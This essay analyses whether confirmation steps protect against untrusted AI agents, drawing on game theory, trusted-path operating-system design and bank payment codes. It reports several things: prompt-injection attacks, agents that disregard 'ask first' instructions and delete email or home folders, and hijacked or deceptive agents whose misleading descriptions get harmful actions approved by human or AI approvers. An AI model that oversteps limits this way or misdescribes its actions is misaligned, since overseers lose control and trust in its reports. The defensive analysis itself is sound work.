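# Do Confirmation Steps Add Security When the Proposer Is Untrusted?

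## What is a confirmation step, and when is the proposer untrusted?

A confirmation step, which engineers often call an approval gate, holds an action until somebody accepts it. Phones prompt the user before an app can use the camera, banks ask customers to confirm a transfer before it leaves the account, and many firms require a second signature on large payments. The party that requests the action is the proposer, and the party that accepts or refuses it is the approver. Either can be a person or a program.

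AI agents have made approval gates much more common. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading mail, editing files or buying things, and carries them out through other software. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the usual safety measure across agent frameworks is to classify each proposed action by risk and pause the risky ones for a person to approve or reject. The approver is there because the agent may be wrong, yet in many systems the approver learns what the agent is about to do from the agent itself. Most of the difficulties with confirmation steps arise from this.

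### One payment in five parts

Suppose a small company lets an AI assistant read its mailbox and use its bank account. A printing firm sends an invoice for 480 euros, and the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay it.

The assistant is the proposer. It reads the invoice and issues a tool call, a structured request to run a command or use a service. Here the call names the payment service and gives a payee, account number, amount and reference. Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) explains that the application hosting the agent asks a server which tools it offers and later invokes one. Yan adds that no central authority checks that a tool's name and description fully describe its effects.

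Before any money moves, a display presents the request to the approver, here the bookkeeper. The display could be, for example, a phone message that reads "Pay 480 euros to the printing firm?" The gate is the software that holds the tool call until an answer arrives, then releases or discards it. The executor carries out the released call. Here, it is the bank's payment service.

Real products often merge these parts. If the assistant writes "Shall I pay?" in a chat window, reads the reply and then pays, it is the proposer, the display and the gate at once. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that anyone who can speak in such a channel can also answer the confirmation question.

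If an adversary controls the assistant and wants to send 4,800 euros to a stranger's account, the outcome depends on what else the adversary controls.

| The adversary controls the assistant and… | What the bookkeeper sees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 4,800 euros to an unknown account | The bookkeeper can refuse, and no money moves |
| the display | 480 euros to the printing firm | The bookkeeper accepts, and 4,800 euros go to the stranger |
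| the approver | Possibly nothing, because somebody else answers | The adversary accepts its own request, and 4,800 euros go to the stranger |
| the gate | 4,800 euros to an unknown account | The bookkeeper refuses, and the payment goes through anyway |
| the executor | 480 euros to the printing firm, correctly shown | The bookkeeper accepts, and the executor sends 4,800 euros to the stranger |

The confirmation step works only in the top row. An adversary who controlled the display but not the proposer would be in a much weaker position, because they could make a good payment look bad or hide a mistake, but could not order a payment. The dangerous combination is control of both the proposer and the display. It is also the easiest one to build by accident, since the agent already produces fluent text about what it is doing and a designer only has to show that text to the user.

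An agent can ask the wrong person for confirmation. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which testers tried to make agents misbehave. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset gave both confirmations, but did not own the system.

The bottom row needs a different remedy from the others, because there the approver saw the right thing and judged it correctly. The system lacked binding, a guarantee that the action executed is exactly the action approved. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reports a milder version of the problem, with no adversary, in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A user clicked "allow always" on a stuck package installation, but the approval covered much more than the installation, and the agent went on to delete the user's home folders.

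### Proposers that err, proposers under someone else's control, and proposers that deceive

A proposer is untrusted when nobody can rely on what it says. It need not have bad intent, and the reason it is untrusted strongly affects how much weight its description of an action deserves.

Some proposers make honest mistakes. The assistant might misread the invoice and enter 4,800 euros. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that in a handful of cases OpenAI's model, running with full access and without a sandbox (a restricted environment that contains the damage), tried to redefine a variable for a temporary directory and wiped the user's home directory. OpenAI said the model "makes an honest mistake". A proposer that makes mistakes usually describes its action sincerely, which helps when the mistake is in the plan. A bookkeeper who reads "I will pay 4,800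 euros" and remembers an invoice for 480 will catch it. Sincerity helps much less when the plan is fine but the command does something else. If a user had asked GPT-5.6 in advance what it was about to do, it would probably have mentioned the temporary directory and not the home directory.

Other proposers are hijacked by content they read. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent is likely to read, such as a web page or an email, and the instructions redirect the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says this can lead to leaked data, actions the user did not intend, or a wrong answer. In the running example, instructions hidden in the printing firm's invoice would lead the assistant to propose a payment to some other account. The assistant may or may not also misdescribe that payment, and Kodathala and colleagues test both cases. In one, the hijacked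 agent describes its action truthfully. In the other, the approver reads a description of the report email the user requested, while the real message goes to the attacker.

Agents have become better at resisting prompt injection. In the 2025 system card, OpenAI's agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of visual-browser tests based on scenarios its testers had found, but it resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch sensitive data and send it out. By September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and as less likely to make unauthorized transactions or lose data. These improvements reduce the number of bad proposals that reach an approver, but they don't affect whether the approver can recognise the ones that do.

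A proposer can also deceive without outside interference. An employee might pad an expense claim and write a plausible note to go with it. Similarly, an AI agent could pursue something its user did not ask for and word its requests so that they are approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions to catch discrepancies, a check that doesn't require knowing why the two differ.

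Designers of permission systems for agents seldom plan for deception. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems. Ten assumed a benign but fallible agent that might suffer prompt injection or make things up. Others guarded against outside data, third-party tools or the company behind the agent, and six defined no threat. The survey's classification of adversaries does not include an agent that deceives for reasons of its own. By contrast, Kodathala and colleagues assume a "fully adversarial" agent that chooses every tool call and every word of narration.

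There is a practical reason to make this assumption, even though it may seem extreme for a commercial product. The bookkeeper who sees a request for 4,800 euros cannot tell a misreading from a hijacking or a lie, and a confirmation step that protects against the worst of these also protects against the other two. However, a design that trusts nothing from the agent is harder to build and discards descriptions that are usually honest and useful.

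### An instruction to ask first is not a gate

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages in bulk. Her screenshots show her asking what it was doing at 6:00 pm and telling it to stop three times over the next three minutes, while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

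Yue attributed the failure to compaction, in which an agent condenses the record of its conversation to make room. She said the same instruction had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. She called it a "rookie mistake", Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

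Of the five parts, only the gate was missing in this incident. Yue was an attentive and unusually well-informed approver, and the chat accurately displayed the deletion commands as they ran, some with comments that stated the intention to trash everything old. But her instruction was only text in the agent's memory, and once that text was gone, nothing stopped the executor from running what the proposer sent. Yan likewise concludes that an instruction in ordinary language "is not necessarily an enforced authorization boundary".

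Many products still partly work this way. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) looked at rules that users write for their agents in plain language and found that enforcement often depends on the agent's own compliance. They consider this no better than "asking the agent to promise to behave". Michael and Roesner classify it as "best-effort compliance from the agent".

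Training a model to ask for confirmation is more reliable than instructing it to. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask before taking actions that affect the outside world, and found that it did so in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI believes is an underestimate. For completing financial transactions, the rate was 100%. The system card presents these results as evidence about the agent's own mistakes, and for that risk they are reassuring. It also lists user confirmations among the defences against prompt injection, but the results are less reassuring there because an injection that hijacks the agent affects the same model that decides whether to ask.

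A gate in software does not depend on the model's memory or good behaviour. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes a gate that ties each approval to the exact command, the folder in which it runs, its settings and the contents of the files it uses. If any of these change after the approval, the software blocks the command. It also blocks the command by default if it cannot reach a screen to ask for approval. The same page lists Claude Code, Codex and Goose as other agents that gate approvals in code. Trusted software of this kind is a mediator if every consequential action has to pass through it before running.

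A gate also has to be switched on, so a user can be running without one even if the product's gate is well built. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the mechanism as a "safety interlock", but by default commands run without approval prompts. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduced an optional automated reviewer and left that default unchanged. These documents don't establish what Yue's copy would have enforced in February.

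### How many agents ask

Most agent systems have a confirmation step in some form. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them (71%) rely on approval at runtime. Their count is based on public documentation, so it may miss internal mechanisms. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June and found that four asked the user to make decisions at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, where they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that the agent controls. In November, Hapuarachchi found that 37 of 38 coding agents and agent runtimes at least document a way for people to approve or interrupt. That count includes systems that document the feature but may not rely on it, which probably explains some of the difference from Wang and colleagues' figure.

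There is little evidence about how well these steps work in use. Hapuarachchi found public reports of approval or interruption in real runs for 22 of the 38 systems. In seven the run recovered fully, and in nine the mechanism failed. Most of the reports come from issue trackers, where people write when something has broken, so these counts are a poor guide to the failure rate. Some products have begun to use a second model as the approver. Anthropic announced this change for most of its paid plans in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

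Prompts also differ in how much they show the approver. Wang and colleagues found that some only read "Allow this action?" with no context, some show the raw command, and others show every changed line of a file. The most common type shows the raw command on a single line. The 71% figure counts all of these as runtime approval.

Whether a confirmation step adds security when the proposer is untrusted depends on two conditions. The approver must see the action that will actually execute, through a route the proposer cannot tamper with (security engineers call this a trusted path when the approver is a person), and must be able to judge that action. Kodathala and colleagues call an independent approval "necessary rather than sufficient", because a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen shows truthfully. For example, a bookkeeper who is correctly shown the stranger's account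 number, but doesn't know what the printing firm's number should be, will probably press accept.

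## What can an approver learn from a description the proposer wrote?

If the bookkeeper's phone shows only a sentence that the assistant wrote, an adversary who controls the assistant can describe a fraudulent request with the same sentence it would have used for the printing firm's invoice. The two requests then look identical, so the bookkeeper has no way to accept the honest one and refuse the other.

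The approver accepts a request carrying text t with probability a(t). The approval rate for harmless requests, q, is the average of a(t) over the mixture of texts that those requests carry, and h is the approval rate for harmful requests. A proposer with a harmful request can draw its text from the same mixture, which makes h equal to q. If it knows which text is most likely to be approved, it can use that text every time, and h becomes the highest value of a(t), which is at least q. An incompetent proposer might do worse, but a security measure should assume a competent one, for which h is at least q.

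Reading more carefully does not help the approver, because a stricter approver lowers a(t) for harmless requests too. Kodathala and colleagues tested AI approvers on such a case, in which the agent's descriptions of an attack and a harmless request were byte-for-byte identical. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, makes the same argument about coding agents, writing that an approver who trusts words chosen by the attacker has "no reliable signal". In Weng's example, the approver saw "Apply the recommended editor settings", but the command fetched code from the internet and ran it. An approver that trusted the text accepted all 22 harmful cases in Weng's test set, though Weng's definition of that approver guaranteed this result.

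### What the gate is worth

Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, L the loss from a harmful action, B the benefit of a harmless one, and c the cost of asking. If the company allows everything, the average request is worth (1 − p)B − pL. With a gate, the company gets only the benefits and losses that the approver lets through, and it pays for the asking, so the average request is worth (1 − p)qB − phL − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the value of the gate compared with allowing everything:

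p(1 − h)L − (1 − p)(1 − q)B − c

The first term is the harm that refusals prevent. The second is the useful work that refusals stop.

When h equals q, the expression simplifies to (1 − q)[pL − (1 − p)B] − c. The term in square brackets is the company's gain from blocking everything, which can be negative. A gate that refuses 3% of requests therefore delivers 3% of that gain, minus c. The company would do at least as well without the gate, by blocking everything if that is a gain and allowing everything if it is a loss. Software that refused 3% of requests at random would have the same effect as the gate without bothering anyone. If h is above q, the gate is worth p(h − q)L less.

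Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), a harmful action costs 100,000 euros, and a harmless one earns 50 euros. The table leaves out the cost of asking.

| Policy | q | h | Value per request, compared with allowing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 0 | 0 | about 50 euros |
| Gate, harmful requests carry ordinary descriptions | 0.97 | 0.97 | about 1.5 euros |
| Gate, harmful requests carry the most convincing descriptions | 0.97 | 0.99 | about −0.5 euros |
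| Gate with an independent display | 0.95 | 0.2 | about 77.5 euros |
| Gate with an approver who never errs | 1 | 0 | 100 euros |

If the bookkeeper's time costs 30 euros an hour, three minutes per request would use up the 1.5 euros. The independent display does far better even though its approver refuses more harmless requests, because here a prevented harm is worth 2,000 times as much as a lost benefit. The 0.2 is only illustrative. Kodathala and colleagues tested a simulated approver that compared the display with the task. They found that forged descriptions succeeded 54% of the time, against 3% with an independent display.

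The company presumably got the assistant to pay invoices, which blocking everything would prevent. Blocking comes out best in this example only because harmful requests are fairly common given how much they cost. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, blocking everything would lose about 40 euros per request compared with allowing everything. The gate with ordinary descriptions would lose about 1.2 euros, and the gate with the independent display would gain about 5.5.

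More generally, a gate is the best of the three policies only when the odds that a request is harmful, p/(1 − p), lie between (1 − q)B/((1 − h)L) and qB/(hL), again ignoring the burden of asking. For the independent display in the example, the gate is best when between one request in about 32,000 and one in about 420 is harmful. When h equals q, both limits are B/L, so the gate is never the best choice. It can be the best choice only if h is below q, which requires the approver to see something that differs between harmful and harmless requests.

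### Cheap talk

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1980s under the name "cheap talk." A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, which the receiver acts on. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* sets out a general framework in which each side's payoff depends on the true situation and the receiver's action but not on the message, so lying carries no penalty in itself.

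Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a receiver can learn when the sender's private information is a single number and the receiver understands the sender's motives. The sender divides the possible values into bands and reveals only which band the true value falls in. Imagine a department head who knows how much money a project needs and would like somewhat more than that. The finance director can't rely on an exact figure from such a person, but may be able to rely on "small", "medium" or "large". Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected it, and the theorem stands.)

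An approver usually has just two options, accept and refuse. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, find that with two options, cheap talk can carry information only if both sides want a yes in some situation and both want a no in another. A sender who wants a yes in every situation always picks a message that produces a yes most often, so the receiver's decision cannot depend on the true situation. An adversary who controls the assistant wants the bookkeeper to accept the payment to the printing firm, to avoid suspicion, and also the payment to the stranger. The adversary and the bookkeeper never both want a refusal, so the bookkeeper learns nothing from the text.

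Economists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium. The receiver ignores the message and does whatever seems best given prior knowledge, which for an approver means accepting everything or refusing everything. This is the same limit the formula gave. Kamada and Siththaranjan also observe that the receiver never does worse in equilibrium than by ignoring the message. This holds only if the approver knows what the sender wants. An approver who simply believes the assistant can do worse than by ignoring it, as in the table's row with a negative value.

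### Statements that cannot be false

The outcome is very different if the sender may withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The label on a box may be vague but must be true. A buyer who reads "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six apples, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller does best to state the exact number, even when it is low.

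Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the customer can watch a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. If the customer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

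The sellers in Grossman's market are as selfish as the sender in a cheap talk game, and they would like to mislead the buyer. The buyer learns the truth anyway because the rules limit what sellers can say. An independent display limits the proposer in a similar way. If trusted software reads the account number and the amount from the payment order, the bookkeeper learns them no matter who controls the assistant or why. The display is stricter than those market rules because the proposer can neither falsify a detail nor leave it out.

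Grossman also explains that if a seller could guarantee a claim and chose not to, buyers would assume he was lying and treat him as if he had said nothing. An approver can apply the same reasoning wherever proof is available. If the printing firm always signs its invoices electronically and the assistant asks for a payment without attaching one, the bookkeeper should treat the missing invoice as a bad sign, however good the explanation sounds.

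This kind of suspicion has limits. Milgrom's result explicitly assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller has withheld something. A bookkeeper knows that every payment has a payee, an account, an amount and a reference, and would notice if one were missing. But few people could list the facts that a description of a long computer command should include.

Limited attention causes a further problem. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items that fit. The buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. A short approval prompt puts the approver in much the same position if the proposer chooses which facts go into it. The selection can mislead even if every line is true, so it matters who selects the facts as well as who writes them.

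### When a proposer-written description still helps

The claim that a gate adds nothing if it shows only the proposer's own text is too strong in general. The argument for it depends on assuming that the proposer wants every request accepted, can write whatever it likes and loses nothing by lying, and that the approver learns only from the text. Each of these assumptions fails in some real systems.

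The assumption that the proposer wants harmful requests accepted doesn't hold for honest mistakes. If an assistant that nobody has hijacked misreads the invoice, a refusal serves both it and the bookkeeper. Kamada and Siththaranjan prove that when the two sides want the same answer in every situation, and that answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no, there is always an equilibrium in which messages are informative. However, their sender knows the true situation, and an assistant that has misread an amount doesn't know that it has. It can report its plan and any doubts, such as that the scan was blurred, but the bookkeeper still has to notice that the plan is wrong.

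Even so, this can be worth a lot. Suppose that in the worked example four out of five harmful requests are honest mistakes, and the bookkeeper catches 70% of those from the description. The remaining fifth are attacks, which pass at the usual rate of 97%. Then h falls to about 0.43, entirely because the bookkeeper catches mistakes, and the gate is worth about 55 euros per request, slightly more than blocking everything.

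Most AI agents probably belong in this mixed category, honest nearly all the time and occasionally under someone else's control. Kamada and Siththaranjan's results for partly aligned interests are less reassuring, because whether messages carry any information depends on the stakes in each situation. A one-shot model also leaves out the effect of past honesty. After months of accurate descriptions, the bookkeeper has good reason to trust what the assistant writes, and so is more likely to approve the one request that an attacker writes.

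An adversary sometimes controls what an agent does but not how the agent describes it, so the assumption that the proposer can write whatever suits the harmful action does not always hold. Kodathala and colleagues tested AI approvers on requests that involved a web address made to look like a familiar one. Shown only the agent's description, the approvers refused 96% of these requests, because the description repeated the suspicious address. When the description left out the harmful detail, such as an extra recipient on an email, they caught none of the attacks. A proposer-written description can therefore expose an attack that changes the action but not the description. Relying on this would be unwise, because in most agents the same model chooses the action and writes the description, and an attacker who can redirect one can often redirect the other.

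We can relax the assumption that the approver decides from the display alone. The bookkeeper, for example, may remember the amount on the invoice or may never have heard of the payee. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener has time to verify at most one. They look for the rule that makes the listener most likely to accept justified requests and reject unjustified ones. An approver with a full inbox also has little time to check, but even one check can make some lies fail.

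But the approver has to check the action itself. In one attack that Kodathala and colleagues model formally, the approver reads "send 5 to alice" and the system sends 500 to an attacker. If the approver phones Alice and she confirms that she is owed 5, the approver has verified everything on the screen, but the 500 still goes to the attacker. Outside knowledge stops descriptions that don't fit what the approver expects, so it works best against attackers who don't know what the approver expects. A hijacked assistant that reads the company's mail has that information. To catch a false description that fits, the approver would have to look at the pending payment on an independent display that the assistant cannot write to, such as the bank's own app.

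The approver also learns from a prompt that some action is pending, whatever the text says. This contradicts the assumption that all of the approver's information comes from words the proposer chose. If the gate is ordinary software outside the agent's control, the agent cannot act without triggering a prompt. A prompt at three in the morning, when nobody has asked for a payment, is suspicious even if the wording is perfect. So are two prompts when the bookkeeper expected only one.

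An adversary can get around this by waiting for a genuine task and replacing its payment with the harmful one. The bookkeeper then sees one prompt at the expected moment. The printing firm will presumably complain that it wasn't paid, but only after the stranger has received the money. The warning is also weaker if prompts are frequent. Kodathala and colleagues point to login systems that send a notification to the user's phone, where an attacker can trigger repeated requests until the user approves a login that the user never started.

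The last assumption to fail is that lying has no consequences for the sender. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the range between *Cheap Talk* and the disclosure models, where a sender can lie but is penalized for it. Grossman likewise requires some event after the sale that rewards sellers according to their true quality. A diamond seller who guarantees the weight in writing, for example, has to take the stone back if it turns out lighter. For a confirmation step, the equivalent is to record the description alongside the action that followed, so that somebody can compare them later. This works only if the description is specific. Grossman contrasts a doctor's class standing, which anyone can look up, with the claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Similarly, it is much easier to show that "pay 480 euros to the printing firm" was false than that "routine account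 maintenance" was.

How much a record deters depends on whether the liar has anything to lose. An employee who pads expense claims could lose their job, and a company that sells a dishonest agent could lose its customers. The person who hid instructions in an invoice loses nothing when the assistant's false description is discovered, and will probably be hard to find. After such an attack, a record helps investigators and may help recover the money. In the formula, a record may lower L, but it lowers p only as far as it deters people.

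The record also has to include what the approver read and be kept where the proposer can't alter it. Kodathala and colleagues' design keeps a log that nobody can rewrite without a secret key, and the user's phone signs a fingerprint of the exact action. In their formal analysis, an approver who relies on the agent's description reads "send 5 to alice" and taps accept, but the phone produces a valid signature for a payment of 500 to the attacker. If the company kept only that signature, its records would show that the approver had approved the payment to the attacker.

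## How do operating systems, banks and wallets protect what the approver sees?

Computer engineers first encountered the problem of false displays at the login screen. On a shared computer, someone can leave a program running that imitates the login screen and sends them the password the next person types.

The US Defense Department published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in August 1983 and made them a department-wide standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The criteria rate the security of computer systems in classes from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. From B2 upwards, systems must have a trusted path between the user and the software that enforces security. *A Guide to Understanding Identification and Authentication in Trusted Systems* (Anderson and Vaughn, 1991) explains that this path gives the person logging in "unforgeable communication"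 with the trusted software, rather than with a program posing as it. According to the guide, B2 is the first class whose architecture is strong enough to support such a path.

| Class | When the system must offer a trusted path | Who may start it |
|---|---|---|
| D to B1 | Never | – |
| B2 | At login | Only the user |
| B3 and A1 | Whenever the user needs to be sure of reaching the trusted software, such as at login or when changing security level | The user or the trusted software |

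The B2 requirement seems to date from 1983, since *DoD STANDARD 5200.28*, a summary of the changes made in 1985, lists none to it.

A confirmation step needs the B3 kind of path. People can start a login themselves, but a confirmation prompt arrives when the proposer asks for something, so the approver has to recognise a message they didn't request. Perhaps for this reason, B3 also requires the path to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". Anderson and Vaughn observe that verifying the computer's identity is as necessary as verifying the person's.

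The criteria also limit how much software the user has to trust. The 1985 text, reproduced in *The Rainbow Books*, requires the trusted part of a B3 system to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse and test. This is the idea behind a mediator, and it applies to displays too, because any program that can write to the approver's screen could show false information there.

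### Keys, screen regions and separate desktops

The best-known trusted path is Ctrl-Alt-Delete. Only Windows responds to the combination, so a user who presses it and then gets a login screen knows that the screen comes from Windows. In Microsoft's *Why is Control-Alt-Delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)?* (2005), an engineer who worked on Windows NT 3.1 recalls that the team needed a key sequence that no application could intercept. Jim Kelly, the security architect, found only one combination that no application on the market already used. Applications had left it alone because it restarted the computer.

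The protection works only if the user presses the keys. Someone who types a password into a box that is already open gets no protection, even if the organisation requires the key press at sign-in. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* warns that if an organisation drops this requirement, a user may give a password to malicious software that imitates the standard sign-in box. Microsoft also acknowledges that dropping it makes signing in easier for people with certain physical impairments. Tablets need a different sequence, and Microsoft's *How does Windows decide what instructions to provide for unlocking the PC?* (2022) lists the power button pressed with either volume-down or the Windows key. With any of these sequences, the user still has to trust Windows and the hardware that carries the key presses.

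Ctrl-Alt-Delete assures users that they are dealing with the operating system only at the moment they press it. Trusted Extensions, a set of security features for Oracle's Solaris operating system, reserves part of the screen to show users throughout a session whether they are dealing with trusted software. Oracle's *Trusted Extensions User's Guide* (2017) describes a stripe along the top that no other window can move or cover. When the user deals with trusted software, for example to change a password, a special symbol appears in the stripe. A hostile program might draw the same symbol in its own window, but it can't draw in the stripe. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* describes a login window that also always stays on top.

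Users have to know several rules to benefit from the stripe. The symbol should be absent while they work in an ordinary window, so its absence is a warning only when they are doing something that affects security. A missing stripe can mean a serious fault, but a stripe that shows during login or on a locked screen is also a reason to call the administrator immediately. Users can easily overlook a missing symbol or stripe, particularly in the middle of other work. Oracle's long list of what the user trusts also includes hardware, firmware, administrative procedures and every program that can reach security-related files.

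When a program requests administrator rights, Windows' User Account Control feature asks the user to approve. By default, the rest of the screen dims and the prompt appears on a "secure desktop", where only trusted system processes can run. Microsoft's *User Account Control* gives two reasons for this separation. On the ordinary desktop, a user might type a password into a fake prompt, or might click the Allow button unknowingly because the mouse pointer appears somewhere other than where the click lands.

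Each exception to the secure desktop adds to what the user trusts. One Microsoft setting lets accessibility programs turn it off for prompts shown to standard users. According to Microsoft, Windows 7 by default asked administrators about changes that programs made, but not about changes the administrators made themselves. Another option removed the dimmed screen. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* recommends against that option unless the computer takes a long time to dim the screen.

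Microsoft describes User Account Control as more of a "defense-in-depth" feature, meaning an extra layer of protection rather than a barrier it promises to keep intact. It reserves the term "security boundary" for a planned successor. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, the successor will ask for approval of every administrative operation, verify the user's identity each time and run the approved program under a separate hidden account. The administrator rights will last only until the program ends. Microsoft listed the feature in an October 2025 update, then withdrew it and postponed the release.

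A reserved stripe and a separate desktop both distinguish trusted software from everything else, but they don't show a user with ten ordinary programs open which one is making a request. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) criticises the high-security workstations of the 1980s for this problem. Those workstations labelled windows by the sensitivity of their data, and their designs almost entirely ignored hostile programs within one level, so two programs with the same label were treated as friendly.

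Shapiro and colleagues designed display software for an experimental operating system called EROS. The software draws the title bar and border of every window. It uses a fixed font, because a program that could choose the font could make the title look like different text. But they found that no label on a border is enough, because a program can draw a picture of another program's window, border included, inside its own. The display software therefore gives the active window a bright border, dims the others and reserves a band at the bottom of the screen for its own labels. When a trusted program is active, all other windows turn red and the band changes.

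The EROS window system has fewer than 4,500 lines of code, a tenth the size of an earlier trusted window system, which makes it realistic for experts to check. Users still have to trust that code and a few special programs, such as the one that checks passwords. They also have to trust whoever supplies the fonts. Shapiro and colleagues know of no technique that stops a distributor from supplying a font that shows the wrong characters.

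The EROS design also gets some approvals without asking the user a question. Text moves from one program to another only if the display software has observed the user perform a paste. If the user pastes with the mouse, a special pointer must first have been visible for a minimum time. A program therefore can't fake a paste request. This works because the user starts the paste, whereas the bookkeeper who has delegated a payment to an assistant makes no such gesture for the software to observe.

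Some imitations are harmless. Shapiro and colleagues point out that a program could imitate the box in which users choose where to save a file, but this would not give it access to the user's files, because only the real box has the authority to open them. The same reasoning applies to User Account Control. If a program draws a false consent prompt and the user clicks yes, Windows never receives the click, so it grants nothing. But if the false prompt asks for a password and the user enters it, the program gets a secret that can be used elsewhere.

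A confirmation step that collects only a yes or no is therefore less vulnerable to imitation than a login screen. The greater risk is that a genuine prompt gives the approver too little information. User Account Control shows which program is requesting administrator rights and who published it, but not what the program will do with those rights, so a user can be certain that the prompt comes from Windows and still not know whether to agree.

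### What you see is what you sign

Researchers on digital signatures have studied what the screen shows more closely than the designers of login screens had to. A digital signature is a number that software computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer's key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the file since, but the check doesn't show what was on the signer's screen.

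The property that would close this gap is called "what you see is what you sign". Weng defines it as a faithful match between what is displayed and what the person signs. Jøsang and AlFayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argue that a signature's security depends on the computer's integrity as well as the strength of the cryptography. If the computer shows one contract and passes another to the signing software, the signer produces a valid signature on a contract they never read.

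What a signer sees can differ from what they sign even when the computer works as intended. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the slogan "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one possible representation of them. Some document formats can contain small programs, so a contract could show a price of 10,000 euros on the day of signing and 100,000 euros a month later. Substituting a font can have a similar effect. Neither method changes the file, so the signature remains valid.

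One remedy is to tie the signature to what the approver sees. Soderstrom (2014), in *Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents*, proposes that people sign a well-defined visual impression, in effect a picture. *What You See is What Gets Signed* describes a system that places a person's signature only on the document the person can see. Both ideas suit contracts, which people read, better than payments, because a bank's computer can't act on a picture and needs the account number and amount as data. Software therefore has to translate between the data and the picture, and the approver has to trust that software.

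Payments are easier to check than contracts because very few facts matter. If a display shows the right amount and account, there is little room for a harmful surprise. European payment rules build on this.

### One transfer through a code-generating device

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The payer then authorises the payment with a code specific to the amount and payee they agreed to, and changing either one invalidates the code. An ordinary one-time password proves that the customer is present but would work for any payment.

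Suppose the bookkeeper's bank issues a small device with its own screen, a button and a secret key that the bank also holds. The bookkeeper, or the assistant, enters a transfer of 480 euros to the printing firm on the office computer. The bank sends back a pattern for the computer's screen, and the device reads the amount and the account number from it. The device shows both, and if the bookkeeper presses the button it computes a six-digit code:

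code = f(key, amount, account, one-time number)

Here f is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The bookkeeper types the code into the computer. The bank computes its own code from the payment order it received, and pays only if the two codes match. If the amounts or accounts differ, the codes will match only by chance, about once in a million attempts. The one-time number prevents anyone from using an old code for a second payment with the same details.

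An adversary who controls the assistant and the office computer can show anything on the computer's screen. The outcome depends on what the device shows and what the bank has received.

| Payment order at the bank | Device shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 480 euros to the printing firm | 480 euros, the firm's account | The bookkeeper enters the code and the firm receives its money |
| 4,800 euros to a stranger | 4,800 euros, the stranger's account | The bookkeeper can withhold the code |
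| 4,800 euros to a stranger | 480 euros, the firm's account | The codes differ and the bank refuses |
| 480 euros to a stranger, because the invoice was false | 480 euros, the stranger's account | The details match the invoice, the bookkeeper enters the code, and the stranger receives the money |

The device's independent display protects the bookkeeper in the second row, and the code's binding does so in the third. Binding alone would not have been enough in the second row. If the bookkeeper had trusted the office computer's screen and entered the code without checking the payment shown on the device, the code would have been valid for the stranger's payment.

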